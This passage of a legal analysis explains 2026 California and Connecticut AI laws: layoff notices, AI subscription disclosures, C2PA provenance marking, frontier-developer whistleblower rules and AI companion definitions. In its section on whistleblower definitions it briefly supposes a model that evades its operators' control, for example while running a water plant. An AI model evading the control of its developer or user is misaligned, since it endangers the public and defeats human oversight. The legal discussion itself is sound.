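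| Employer with no such connection | Must still answer | Does not select the option | Adds nothing about AI |

California requires much more from an employer that meets its test. In the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), the notice must include:

1. the number, occupations and work locations of the layoffs substantially due to the technology;
2. the job functions that the technology will automate;
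3. the type of AI or other technology;
4. a statement at the top that the notice is for a technology displacement.

California's Employment Development Department must publish summaries of these notices and a quarterly statewide total. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law leaves the existing thresholds, sixty-day notice period and penalties unchanged. Those penalties include up to $500 for each day an employer fails to give the required notice.

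According to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), the bill once required 90 days' notice of layoffs affecting 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. It would also have given some displaced workers the first chance at other jobs with the employer. Legislators dropped these provisions, but late in the process they made the causation test easier to meet. The June 22 version, which Thomson Reuters (2026) described in an attorney analysis, had covered only layoffs "caused in whole" by technology that replaced jobs, so almost any employer could have avoided the requirement by pointing to a second cause.

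Under that version, Brass City's fall in orders might have excused it from disclosing anything. The final version would require it to disclose if its plant were in California, because the cameras account for 35 of the 60 layoffs. The software company that cut support staff to pay for AI would probably have nothing to add to a California notice, since no technology replaced those workers, but it should probably answer yes in Connecticut. An employer with sites in both states can therefore give different answers about the same round of layoffs without contradicting itself, but it should record why they differ.

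Legislators also removed a requirement that companies report when AI leads them to permanently stop hiring for a job. The final law instead requires the Employment Development Department to study the effects of AI on hiring and report by January 1, 2028.

Giella gave July 2027 as the start of SB 951, but the final text contains no delayed start date, and most California laws without one begin on the next January 1. She may have been thinking of SB 947, which Newsom signed the same day. That law restricts the use of automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, and Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026) gives its start date as July 1, 2027. An employer planning California layoffs for early 2027 shouldn't count on having until July to comply with SB 951.

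## Selling AI subscriptions to Connecticut residents

Section 1 of the Act would have required almost anyone selling a paid product with an AI feature to give Connecticut customers a written notice of its limits and get their written acceptance before charging them. A second law repealed section 1 in June, before it could take effect, and replaced it with a much narrower rule. The official text of Public Act 26-15 still gives section 1 a start date of October 1, 2026.

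The second law began as House Bill 5222, a long consumer protection bill. According to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026), the House passed it on May 5 and the Senate on May 6, days after the final vote on SB 5. Lamont signed SB 5 on May 27 and HB 5222 on June 2, so section 1 of SB 5 was law for six days. Section 67 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) repeals that section, and section 46 contains its replacement, which took effect on October 1.

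The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) calls the new provisions "substantially similar" to the old ones. That is true of what a provider has to do, but far fewer providers have to do it:

| | Section 1 (repealed) | Section 46 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Anything that "uses or incorporates" AI | Technology that uses machine learning to generate images, audio or video |
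| Seller | Anyone doing business in the state who offers the product by subscription | Only a seller that also creates the system |
| Size | No threshold | More than one million users a month |
| Customer | Any Connecticut resident | A Connecticut resident who is not acting for work or business |

### Which subscriptions the rule covers

Suppose a company sells a chatbot for $20 a month, and two million people worldwide use it, most of them for free. If the chatbot can draw pictures or answer aloud, section 46 covers the paid plan. The section's threshold counts "users", which includes people who don't pay and people who live outside Connecticut.

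The rule probably does not cover a chatbot that only writes text. The attorney general could argue that it does, because the definition includes "any system utilizing deep learning" or natural language processing as well as systems that produce images, audio or video, and because the notice must cover limits on tokens, the small units in which AI companies measure text. But if every system that used deep learning qualified, the words "images, audio or video" would be unnecessary. The token requirement could also apply just to chatbots that draw pictures, since they limit text by the token too.

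Section 1 would clearly have covered a streaming service that recommends films with AI. The Act's definition of AI, summarized in the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026), lists recommendations among the outputs that make a system AI. Section 46 excludes the service because choosing a film is not generating one. The service would still be excluded if it used AI to dub its films into Spanish, because its customers would be paying for films rather than a system that generates audio.

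A $12 fitness app that adjusts each workout with AI would also have come under section 1, however few customers it had. It comes under section 46 only if it generates media, such as a synthetic coach's voice, and has more than a million users. Its maker must also be the one who "creates, codes or otherwise produces" the system, and it is uncertain whether a maker that licenses the voice model from another company qualifies. The maker could argue that the other company created the system. The attorney general could answer that the app is itself a technology that generates audio, and that the maker coded it.

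The rule does not cover a small app, such as one with 200,000 users, because its maker either did not create the AI system or created one that is too small. It also does not cover a phone company that resells a well-known chatbot with its plans, because the phone company did not create the chatbot.

**Free services.** Both versions define a subscription as an exchange for a "fee, remuneration or compensation of any kind from the consumer". People do not normally call a free account a subscription, and an advertiser's payment does not come "from the consumer". But personal data has commercial value, so one could argue that a person who lets a free image generator train on her photographs is compensating it, and the words "of any kind" support that argument. If data always counted as compensation, every free sign-up to a large image generator would need a written notice and acceptance, which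 is a lot to infer from those words. The argument is stronger where the provider plainly trades the service for data, for example by giving the $20 plan free to anyone who agrees to let it keep their images.

A designer in Bridgeport who buys an image generator for client work is not a consumer under section 46, though she would have been under section 1. The provider usually can't distinguish her from a neighbor who uses the same plan to make birthday cards. Unless it sells separate business accounts, the provider would do better to show the notice to everyone with a Connecticut address.

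Sellers outside section 46 may still have duties under Connecticut's general subscription cancellation law. Amendments to that law require annual renewal reminders and more ways to cancel, according to a State of Connecticut (2026) press release. Subscription Insider's *Connecticut AG Warns Businesses It Will Enforce Subscription Cancellation Rules* dates the changes to July 1 and notes that the law excludes certain services that are mostly audiovisual content. The fitness app therefore probably has to send the reminders, while the streaming service may not have to.

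### What a new subscriber must be told

The first notice has to contain enough material information for a reasonable consumer to decide whether to buy or keep the subscription. Section 46 requires two things in particular:

1. any limits on quantity or quality that the provider may impose, including limits on tokens, images or transcription and limits that depend on the customer's conduct;
2. whether the provider has discretion to limit or remove access to any function, or to reduce its quantity or quality.

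The list is a minimum. It omits price and the renewal date, though buyers would seem to need both to decide whether to buy. The second item covers "whether" the provider has discretion, so a provider that has none should say so.

An invented image generator, InkOwl, might write:

> **Before you subscribe to InkOwl Plus**
>
> InkOwl Plus costs $20 a month and renews every month until you cancel. You can make up to 300 images a month. When many people are using InkOwl, we may make you wait or use a smaller model that draws less detail. If you break our content rules, we may turn off image editing or close your account. We can also lower these limits, remove features or change the model while you are subscribed.
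>
> ☐ I have read and accept these terms.

Providers are more likely to leave out the sentence about the smaller model than any other. A plan that still includes 300 images but generates them with a weaker model at busy times has a limit on quality, even though the customer may never notice the switch.

"Usage limits apply" would probably not be enough, because it doesn't state the limit. Some providers cannot promise a number because they ration use according to demand, but they can explain what the limit depends on and give a usual range. PYMNTS's *Connecticut Requires AI Companies to Disclose Subscription Limits* linked the law to a federal class action against Anthropic over allegedly unclear usage limits on its Claude Max plan, which are the sort of term the notice is meant to make prominent.

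### Whether a click is written acceptance

Section 46 requires the provider to disclose the subscription's terms, as many laws do, and also requires the consumer to give the provider "a written notice" that she has accepted them. Without the consumer's notice, the provider may not start the subscription or take any money. According to an early April description by the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, the committee version of SB 5 required notice only from the provider. The Senate's amendment later that month added the consumer's acceptance.

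Section 46 does not define "written". Subscription Insider's *Connecticut Requires Written Acceptance for Certain AI Subscription Renewals* (2026) notes that the section does not prescribe a screen, button wording or process. Whether a click counts as written therefore depends on general law. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 provides that a record cannot be denied legal effect just because it is electronic, and Connecticut's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act has a similar rule. So a click that sends the provider a record of the words "I accept these terms" should be a written notice. Section 46 does not require a signature.

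Clicking "Subscribe" above a small link to forty pages of terms may not be enough, because it shows that the customer wanted the product but is weaker evidence that she accepted the key terms. Continuing to use the service or letting a card payment go through is not a written notice. InkOwl should put the terms and a checkbox on one screen, leave the box empty for the customer to tick, and record the time and the version of the text. If the customer pays through a phone's app store, that screen has to come before the store's payment page, which InkOwl doesn't control.

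The provider's own notice may be the bigger legal risk. Where another law requires a business to give a consumer information in writing, E-SIGN allows electronic delivery only if the consumer first consents. Before that, the business has to explain any right to a paper copy, how to withdraw consent and what equipment the consumer needs. The consumer then has to consent in a way that reasonably shows she can open the electronic version. A large provider may already do this during sign-up, but one that relies on a pop-up alone should check whether it meets these requirements.

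### A $20 subscription that renews on October 15

Suppose a woman in Norwalk bought InkOwl Plus on August 15, 2026. InkOwl charged her $20 that day and again on September 15, before section 46 took effect. The next charge was due on October 15.

Section 46 applies to that charge. It forbids a provider to "renew a subscription" or collect a fee for a renewal without the notice and acceptance, and it makes no exception for customers who signed up earlier. Connecticut law generally presumes that a statute does not impose new obligations retroactively, but a renewal in October is a new event, so the presumption doesn't help InkOwl much. What it had to do depended on what it had shown her in August and on whether anything had changed:

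| What happened in August | Change on October 15 | What InkOwl needed before charging her |
|---|---|---|
| She saw the limits and InkOwl's discretion, and ticked a box to accept them | None | Probably nothing more |
| She clicked "Subscribe" above a link to the full terms | None | A full notice and her acceptance |
| She saw the terms and ticked the box | 300 images become 200 | Notice of the new limit and her acceptance |
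| She saw the terms and ticked the box | 300 images become 400 | The same, because the limit has been "modified" |
| She saw the terms and ticked the box | $20 becomes $25 | Probably notice of the new price and her acceptance |

The fourth row is odd, but the renewal rule covers modified limits whether they have become better or worse. The last row is less certain because the specific list for renewals covers only limits and discretion, not price. But that list is a minimum, and the general requirement to disclose "key terms and conditions" also applies to renewals.

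If she ignored the request, InkOwl could not charge her on October 15, but it could move her to its free plan or suspend her account until she replied. If 3,000 Connecticut subscribers overlooked the email, InkOwl would lose $60,000 a month. A provider therefore has good reason to ask well before the renewal date, and to ask inside the app, where customers have to respond before they make another image.

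An annual plan raises a different problem if the customer pays monthly. If the woman had committed in August to a full year at $20 a month, her October payment would not be a renewal. But section 46 also forbids collecting a fee "for an initial subscription" without the notice and acceptance, and read literally, that includes the October installment. InkOwl would have a better retroactivity argument here, because both sides agreed to the whole year before the law took effect. Sending the notice anyway would cost less than a legal dispute over the question.

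### Whether an unchanged renewal needs fresh acceptance

The first row of the table is right only if a subscriber's earlier acceptance carries over to renewals, which is open to dispute. If it doesn't, a monthly subscriber might have to accept the same terms twelve times a year.

There is a reasonable argument that the provider must meet both conditions at every renewal. Section 46 lists renewing a subscription separately from entering into one and applies both conditions to each. It also requires a different kind of notice for renewals, which suggests that the legislature expected one every time. The contents listed for that notice are only a minimum, so even when no limit has changed, the provider can still set out the key terms and ask the customer to accept them.

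The opposing argument starts with the verb tense. A provider may renew if it "has provided" the notice and the consumer "has provided" her acceptance. If the customer accepted the same terms in August, both conditions are still met in October. The specific items required in a renewal notice are also all things that are new or modified. If nothing has changed, the provider has none of these to disclose, and it would be strange to require written acceptance of an empty notice.

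The general cancellation law also fits this reading better, because its annual reminders make sense only if subscriptions can renew automatically. A specific rule for AI could override the general one, but a legislature that wanted to end automatic renewal for the largest AI products would probably have said so more directly.

The second argument is stronger, although no court has considered it and published commentary doesn't settle the matter. Subscription Insider writes that providers cannot renew until they have given "the required notice" and received acceptance, but doesn't discuss what happens when no notice is required. The law firm Covington observes that the definition of a subscription does not appear to be limited to plans that renew automatically, which would mean it also covers a one-month pass that expires, but the firm doesn't discuss unchanged renewals.

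A provider can reduce the risk when the customer signs up. InkOwl could change its box to read "I accept these terms for this month and for every renewal on the same terms." The attorney general might still argue that the customer must accept each renewal separately, but InkOwl would at least have her written agreement to the renewals.

### Changes between renewals

Section 46 applies when a subscription starts, when it renews and when the provider collects a fee for either. It doesn't require a provider to give notice on the day it removes a feature. PYMNTS's *Connecticut Makes AI’s Fine Print a Consumer Protection Issue* (2026) makes the rule sound more protective than it is by describing new obligations for providers that change limits or features after customers sign up.

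The gap is short for a monthly plan. But if InkOwl sold a year's subscription in advance and cut the limit from 300 images to 200 in the second month, section 46 might not require it to tell customers for another ten months. In the notice at the start, InkOwl would have told them only that it could lower the limit.

At the next renewal, InkOwl would have only a weak argument that the limit had not been "modified for the subscription renewal term". The limit was already 200 when the old term ended, but customers had only ever accepted 300.

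The rule also gives providers a reason to claim as much discretion as possible from the start. A provider that reserves the right to change anything has disclosed its discretion and will never have more to announce, but customers would learn very little from its notice. A provider that tells customers it has no power to cut features, and then cuts them, risks a deception claim under CUTPA's general prohibition.

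### What lawyers advised and what providers did

Law firms gave only general advice about sign-up screens. In May, before the repeal, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) told sellers to update their subscription agreements and "onboarding flows". In June, Morrison Foerster recommended auditing terms of service and disclosure processes before October 1. Davis Polk's *Connecticut's AI legislation* (2026), dated September 3, suggested revising onboarding and renewal disclosures. None of the three described an acceptable screen or discussed whether a click was enough.

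The June and September alerts also described the repealed section 1, as did Sidley's *Trending Issues in State AI Regulation* (2026). WilmerHale's *What Companies Should Know About Connecticut's New Omnibus AI Law* (2026) warned that the rule would "sweep in many types of services with an AI element". A small fitness app maker that followed this advice could have spent the summer rebuilding its checkout to meet a requirement that did not apply to it.

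A web search found no changes to the terms or checkout of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for Connecticut. This is weak evidence that their makers did nothing, because a provider can show an extra screen to customers with a Connecticut billing address without announcing it. A provider whose sign-up page already listed the subscription's limits above an acceptance box may also have had little to change.

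## Large AI developers: marking generated media and protecting staff who report dangers

Since October 1, 2026, section 15 of the Act has required makers of large image, audio and video generators to embed provenance data (information about a file's origin) in the media their systems produce. This duty is in addition to the subscription notice. Section 2, which took effect the same day, protects staff who report dangers at companies that train the largest AI models. Few companies fall under either section, though a company like OpenAI has to comply with both.

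### What section 15 requires

As enacted, SB 5 requires a covered provider to include provenance data that lets a consumer assess whether the provider's system created or materially altered the content. The provider must also use reasonable methods to make that data hard to tamper with, remove or separate from the file. Both duties apply only as far as is "commercially and technically reasonable".

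If a customer uses InkOwl to add a crowd to a photograph of an empty stadium, InkOwl has to mark the result. It doesn't have to if she only crops or brightens the photograph, because the section lists those as minor modifications.

Section 15 does not require a visible label, but consumers have to be able to use the mark, so a hidden one that only InkOwl could read would not be enough. InkOwl needs to either use a format that public tools can read or offer its own checker. The data in the mark doesn't have to identify the customer or reveal trade secrets.

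The section names one acceptable method, the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sidley treats the standard as an example, and the words "including, but not limited to" support that reading. A provider can probably choose another method that works as well.

### How C2PA signs a file, and how the data gets lost

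When InkOwl makes an image under the C2PA standard, its software takes these steps:

1. It writes statements about the image, such as that an AI system created it and when.
2. It runs the image data through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different string.
3. It ties the statements and the hash together in a record called a claim.
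4. It signs the claim with a secret key. A certificate from an outside authority links the matching public key to InkOwl.
5. It packs the statements, claim, signature and certificate into a bundle called a manifest, and stores that in the file.

Anyone with a C2PA reader can then check the image. The reader recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the manifest, uses the public key to test the signature, and checks whether a trusted authority issued the certificate. If someone has repainted part of the image, the hashes won't match. An editing program that supports C2PA can add its own manifest and keep InkOwl's in the file's history.

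The signature makes the data hard to forge but doesn't stop people from removing it. A screenshot is a new file with no manifest. Many social networks discard the manifest when they compress an upload, and free software can delete it in seconds. Readers therefore can't tell whether a file without a manifest is an ordinary photograph or a generated image that has lost its data.

An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the image itself that survives most compression and cropping, and a checker can use it to find a stored copy of the lost manifest. It is uncertain whether section 15 requires a watermark. A provider that uses only a signed manifest can point out that the legislature named the C2PA standard as a reasonable method. The attorney general could reply that the standard also allows for watermarks, and that a manifest that disappears in a screenshot is not "difficult to remove".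 This reply gets stronger as more of the provider's competitors use both manifests and watermarks.

Section 15 does not forbid customers or social networks from removing the data, so InkOwl could comply fully and most of its images could still circulate without any sign of where they came from.

### Which generators the section covers

Section 15 applies only to generators that meet the threshold of one million users a month and are publicly accessible to Connecticut consumers for personal use. Government agencies are exempt.

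The section does not specify where the million users must live, but a worldwide count is the better reading. The section defines "consumer" as a Connecticut resident and uses that word for public access, but it uses the broader word "users" for the count. If only residents counted, more than a quarter of the state's roughly 3.7 million people would have to use the same generator before its maker had any duty. So if InkOwl has 1.4 million users, with only 15,000 of them in Connecticut, it is probably covered.

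The act sets no averaging period for user counts. A generator might jump from 300,000 users to 1.4 million in November because of a popular new feature, then fall back in December. Its maker would arguably have to mark only the files generated in November. A provider that close to the threshold would do better to mark all its files than to monitor its user count.

The duty applies only to images, audio and video, so the provider of a chatbot that also draws pictures has to mark the pictures but not the written answers. Spoken answers are a less clear case because they are generated audio, but a provider could plausibly argue that marking live speech nobody saves as a file isn't technically reasonable. That argument would be weaker for a recording the customer can download.

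Businesses that only use a generator have no duty under section 15. If a Hartford advertising agency makes a billboard with InkOwl, the agency doesn't have to mark it. The section also excludes "any business-to-business use, sale, licensing or distribution" of a generator, so InkOwl could leave the data out of images it makes for corporate accounts.

That exclusion may leave a gap. Suppose InkOwl licenses its model to a greeting-card app with two million users. InkOwl can rely on the exclusion, and the app's maker can argue that it didn't create the system, as it could under the subscription rule.

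Narrower exclusions apply to products that provide only video games or interactive experiences, and to systems used only for upscaling, noise reduction or compression.

### California's law changed the day before

California passed a similar law in 2024. Its legislature later postponed the start from January 1 to August 2, 2026, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). The original law covered generators with more than one million monthly visitors or users and required providers to offer both visible and hidden labels, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

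That version lasted about two months. On September 30, California enacted SB 1000, which took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that it removed the user threshold and the visible label option. Earlier comparisons are therefore out of date, including one Davis Polk published on August 27, which listed the same one-million-user threshold for Connecticut, California, Utah and Washington.

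The text of SB 1000 reproduced by CalMatters (2026) now differs from section 15 in most respects:

| | Connecticut | California since September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | More than one million users a month | None |
| Content of the hidden data | Enough for a consumer to assess whether the system made or altered the file | Provider's name, system name and version, date and time, unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the file |
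| Resistance to removal | "Difficult" to remove, by reasonable methods | Permanent or "extraordinarily difficult" to remove, to the extent technically feasible |
| Checking tool | Not required as such | Free tool that accepts an uploaded file or a link |
| Licensing to other businesses | Excluded | Provider must tell licensees about their duties and act within 72 hours if it knows that one has broken them |
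| Penalty | Up to $5,000 per wilful violation, under CUTPA | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |

It makes sense for most providers to design for California's law. If InkOwl had only 200,000 users, section 15 would not cover it, but California would still require it to mark every image if Californians could use it. Thirty days of failing to do so could cost it $150,000. A provider that meets California's standard for how hard a mark must be to remove should also meet Connecticut's, but a signed manifest without a watermark might satisfy only Connecticut's.

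California will also impose duties on large online platforms, for which Connecticut has no equivalent. Davis Polk notes that these platforms will have to detect and label AI-generated content using provenance data, and Orrick gives January 1, 2027 as the date the duties begin.

### What OpenAI and Google already embedded

The largest providers were marking images well before Connecticut required it. OpenAI announced in February 2024 that it was adding C2PA data to DALL·E 3 images, and warned that taking a screenshot or uploading an image to social media could remove the data. In September 2025, it said that every video from its new Sora 2 generator would carry C2PA data and, at launch, a visible watermark. Google announced in November 2025 that images from its Nano Banana Pro model would include both C2PA data and SynthID, its invisible watermark. It also let people upload an image to its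 Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI had made it.

These two companies probably had little to build for October 1, at least for images and video. Their announcements don't establish that every product complied on that date, and they include less information about audio. The section probably meant more work for a company whose generator had two or three million users and no marking system.

### How much computing makes a frontier developer

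Under Section 2, a frontier developer is one that trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks.

The usual estimate of the computing that training takes is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the pieces of its training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to correct the parameters.

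Most leading developers keep these figures private, but Meta and DeepSeek published theirs for two well-known open models from 2024:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 percent |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38 percent |
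| An invented larger model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 120 percent |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which is why it needed so little computing. To reach 10^26 operations in about four months, a developer would need roughly 25,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second.

The formula covers only the initial training, but Section 2 also counts fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts). A developer that spent 7 × 10^25 operations on initial training and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would be over the threshold.

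The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of California's 2025 law on frontier models, listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to exceed the same threshold in January 2026. Other developers may well have exceeded it without publishing their figures, and section 2 would still cover them.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model. Connecticut's act also covers a person who intends to train one. A startup that does business in Connecticut and has raised money and ordered chips for a 10^26-operation training run is therefore already a frontier developer under the act.

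### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Suppose a Stamford software company downloads an open model that took its maker 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. The company fine-tunes all one trillion parameters on a billion tokens of insurance documents. By the same formula, the fine-tuning takes 6 × 10^21 operations, or 0.006 percent of the threshold.

The company could still be a frontier developer on one reading. The total is "inclusive of any computing power used for original training", and that phrase isn't limited to training by the same company. If the original maker's operations count, anyone who fine-tunes such a model exceeds the threshold as soon as they start.

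The better reading excludes the Stamford company. A frontier developer is someone who trains a model and "in doing so, uses, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations, and the company used almost none. On this reading, the words about original training prevent a developer from splitting its own work into stages and counting only the last. California's wording is clearer because its test is how much computing "the person has used, or intends to use".

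If the Stamford company is wrong about this, it would have little more to do than check that its policies and contracts don't allow retaliation and notify any staff responsible for the serious risks that section 2 lists, though it may have no such staff.

### Which reports the Act protects

Section 2 forbids two kinds of policy or contract. The first would let the developer punish any employee for conduct that Connecticut's general whistleblower statute already protects. That conduct includes reporting a suspected violation of state or federal law, according to the statute's text on FindLaw.

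The second kind concerns "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing certain serious risks. A policy may not allow anyone with authority over them, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate the issue they report, to punish them for reporting it. What they report doesn't have to violate any law, but they need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has done something that poses a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk.

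A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

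For example, suppose an engineer at a hypothetical developer finds during testing that a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and her managers continue developing it anyway. She may not be able to name a law they have broken, so the general statute might not help her, but section 2 covers her report.

It is unclear how many employees Connecticut's definition covers. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's similar definition could include only a small safety team, or it could include everyone in information security, because protecting a model's weights (its trained parameters) is part of managing the risk of theft. A developer loses almost nothing by notifying too many people, so it should interpret the definition broadly.

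The institute says that California's law doesn't cover contractors, whom frontier companies often use to test models for dangers. Connecticut defines an employee as "any person engaged in service to an employer in a business of his employer", which gives contractors a slightly stronger claim to protection. But the definition still requires an employer, and an outside testing firm's staff would probably not qualify.

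Morrison Foerster observes that the definitions in California and New York also cover a model that evades the control of its developer or user, and that Connecticut's doesn't. The omission may matter less than it seems, because a model that escaped and then killed more than fifty people would usually have done something that counts as murder or assault anyway. The omission leaves a gap for accidents, such as a model that evades its operators while running a water plant and unintentionally contaminates the supply.

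Section 2 also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the same exclusion in California's law, noting that atomic bomb tests in Nevada were lawful but harmed people's health. An engineer worried about a lawful military use of Halyard's model would face the same exclusion in Connecticut.

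### The undefined "frontier model"

The definition of catastrophic risk refers to a "frontier model", but section 2 does not define that term. California's SB 53 defines it as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The omission matters if Halyard also has a small biology model that took only 10^24 operations to train. A covered employee who reported that this model could help design a virus might not be reporting a catastrophic risk if "frontier model" has its California meaning, but she would be if the term means any foundation model that a frontier developer builds.

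The first reading is more natural because the drafters plainly borrowed from California and used "foundation model" elsewhere when they wanted the broader term. But the exclusions from catastrophic risk refer to foundation models, which would be odd if the risk could come only from frontier models. California's own whistleblower rules don't have this ambiguity. *Labor Code section 1107* uses "foundation model" in its definition of catastrophic risk, so a small model can count there.

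Until a court settles the point, Halyard should protect reports about any of its models. It would gain little by arguing that an employee's report about a dangerous model was unprotected because the model was too small.

### A ban on policies or on retaliation

Under section 2, a developer may not "make, adopt, enforce or enter into" a policy or contract that provides for retaliation. This is narrower than Davis Polk's summary, which says that the section prohibits developers from retaliating against covered employees. If a manager at Halyard fired the engineer against company policy, it isn't obvious that Halyard would have broken section 2.

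The attorney general could argue that a decision to fire someone for making a report is a rule or policy, at least if senior managers approve it. This argument is plausible for a pattern of dismissals but strained for a single one.

Section 2 would give the engineer no express right to sue, but it preserves other remedies. If she had reported a suspected crime to a public agency, she could use the general whistleblower statute. Otherwise, she could try a wrongful discharge claim, which the Connecticut Supreme Court has allowed since *Sheets v. Teddy's Frosted Foods* (1980) for dismissals that violate an important public policy. Section 2 is good evidence of such a policy. She would have a clearer route in California, because SB 53 lets a successful plaintiff recover attorney's fees.

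### Notices and the anonymous channel

Every frontier developer must tell its covered employees about their rights. It can choose between two methods:

1. keep a notice posted in every workplace, give an equivalent one to new covered employees, and send one periodically to those who work remotely; or
2. send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure that each one acknowledges it.

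Halyard's notice might read:

> **Reporting dangers from our models**
>
> Connecticut law protects you if you report an issue that gives you reasonable cause to believe Halyard AI has created a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. You do not need to show that we broke a law. None of our policies or contracts allows anyone to punish you for such a report.

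The full notice should also explain what a catastrophic risk is, because few employees will know about the thresholds of fifty people and $1 billion. A developer that chose the annual method had no good reason to delay the first notice, since the duty began in 2026 and an email costs nothing, though it might argue that it has until October 1, 2027 to send it.

Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue, must also have an anonymous reporting process by January 1, 2027. The revenue total covers the most recently completed year and includes parent companies, subsidiaries and sister companies. If Halyard has revenue of $300 million in 2025 and $600 million in 2026, it will become a large developer on January 1, 2027, the same day the process is due.

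The process must accept any good-faith report from a covered employee about a danger due to catastrophic risk, and give her reasonable updates on the investigation and the company's response. Halyard therefore needs a system that can reply to someone it can't identify, such as a web form that issues a case number and password. Officers and directors must receive the reports and updates at least quarterly, except any officer or director accused in the report.

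California already requires a similar channel. Its Labor Code, reproduced by FindLaw, requires monthly updates and lets covered employees use the channel to report violations of SB 53. A large developer that complies with California's law could meet most of Connecticut's requirements by opening the same channel to covered employees everywhere.

### The $1,000 penalty

Halyard could owe up to $200,000 for failing to notify 200 covered employees if a court counted each employee as a separate violation, since the maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation. California's maximum penalty for violating its whistleblower protections is $10,000 per violation, which the Institute for Law & AI calls "meagre" for companies of this size.

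The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's attorney general to produce an annual public report, starting in January 2027, with anonymized information about covered employees' reports. Connecticut requires no public report, so outsiders may never learn whether anyone has used a developer's channel.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic had promised their staff

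OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024, and in October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities. In it, Anthropic promised a process for staff to report violations of the policy anonymously, protection from retaliation, and a way to escalate reports to the board.

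OpenAI's hotline was open to more people than section 2 requires. Anthropic's promise was narrower in one respect, because it concerned breaches of the company's own policy, and an employee might see a catastrophic risk that the policy permits. Both commitments predate the Act, so they can't show whether covered employees received the Connecticut notice by October 1. A developer can give that notice by internal email or office poster and has no duty to publish it.

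## Chatbots and social media used by minors

Sections 4 to 6 of the Act set rules for AI companions from January 1, 2027, and section 39 sets rules for social media feeds from January 1, 2028. Suppose a company runs Larkspur, an invented app where people chat with fictional characters and post their favorite conversations to a shared feed. The company has never asked users their age, but many mention their teachers, which suggests that some are minors. In mid-September 2026, the company would have had three and a half months to prepare its characters and more than fifteen months to prepare its feed.

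### What counts as an AI companion

Section 4, as enacted, defines an AI companion as any AI with a natural language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The definition applies whether or not the maker intended users to grow attached to the AI. Seven exclusions exempt most chatbots built for a single job.

| Product | Likely result | What could change it |
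|---|---|---|
| Bank's service bot | Not a companion | The bank markets it as a friend |
| Game character | Not a companion if it can talk only about the game | Players can get it to discuss their own lives |
| Homework tutor | Not a companion if it keeps to the curriculum | It offers open-ended conversation |
| General assistant with memory | Probably a companion | A court decides that "relationship" means an emotional bond |
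| Companionship app, such as Larkspur | A companion | Nothing realistic |

One exclusion covers chatbots that serve only certain purposes, including customer service and financial services, unless they are marketed to consumers as companions. A bank's chatbot still serves a banking purpose when a customer mentions his divorce while asking about a joint account. The bank would lose the exclusion if it advertised the chatbot as "a friend who's always up for a chat". Even then, a chatbot that retains nothing about customers between chats could hardly sustain a relationship with them.

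The exclusion for games is stricter. It applies only if a character's replies stay within the game and the character cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or sustain a conversation on topics unrelated to the game. A blacksmith with scripted lines qualifies, but one that runs on a language model does not if a player can get it to talk about bullying at school. A game with a story about grief or addiction may not qualify either, because its characters discuss mental health as part of the plot.

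A narrow educational tool is exempt from the chatbot rules if it is for school or instructional settings, supports only curriculum-aligned objectives and offers no open-ended companionship. A tutoring chatbot that parents buy for home use might not be in an "instructional setting". Its maker could rely instead on the business exclusion, which lists "education" among its purposes. But if that word excluded every educational chatbot, the detailed conditions for educational tools would have almost no purpose. It may refer only to a business's own training. The maker would therefore be safer meeting the detailed conditions, in particular by keeping the tutor from having long personal conversations with students.

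The hardest case is a general assistant, like ChatGPT or Claude, that remembers earlier conversations. Sidley warns that the companion rules may lead to age gates or significant redesigns for many general language models as well as companion apps.

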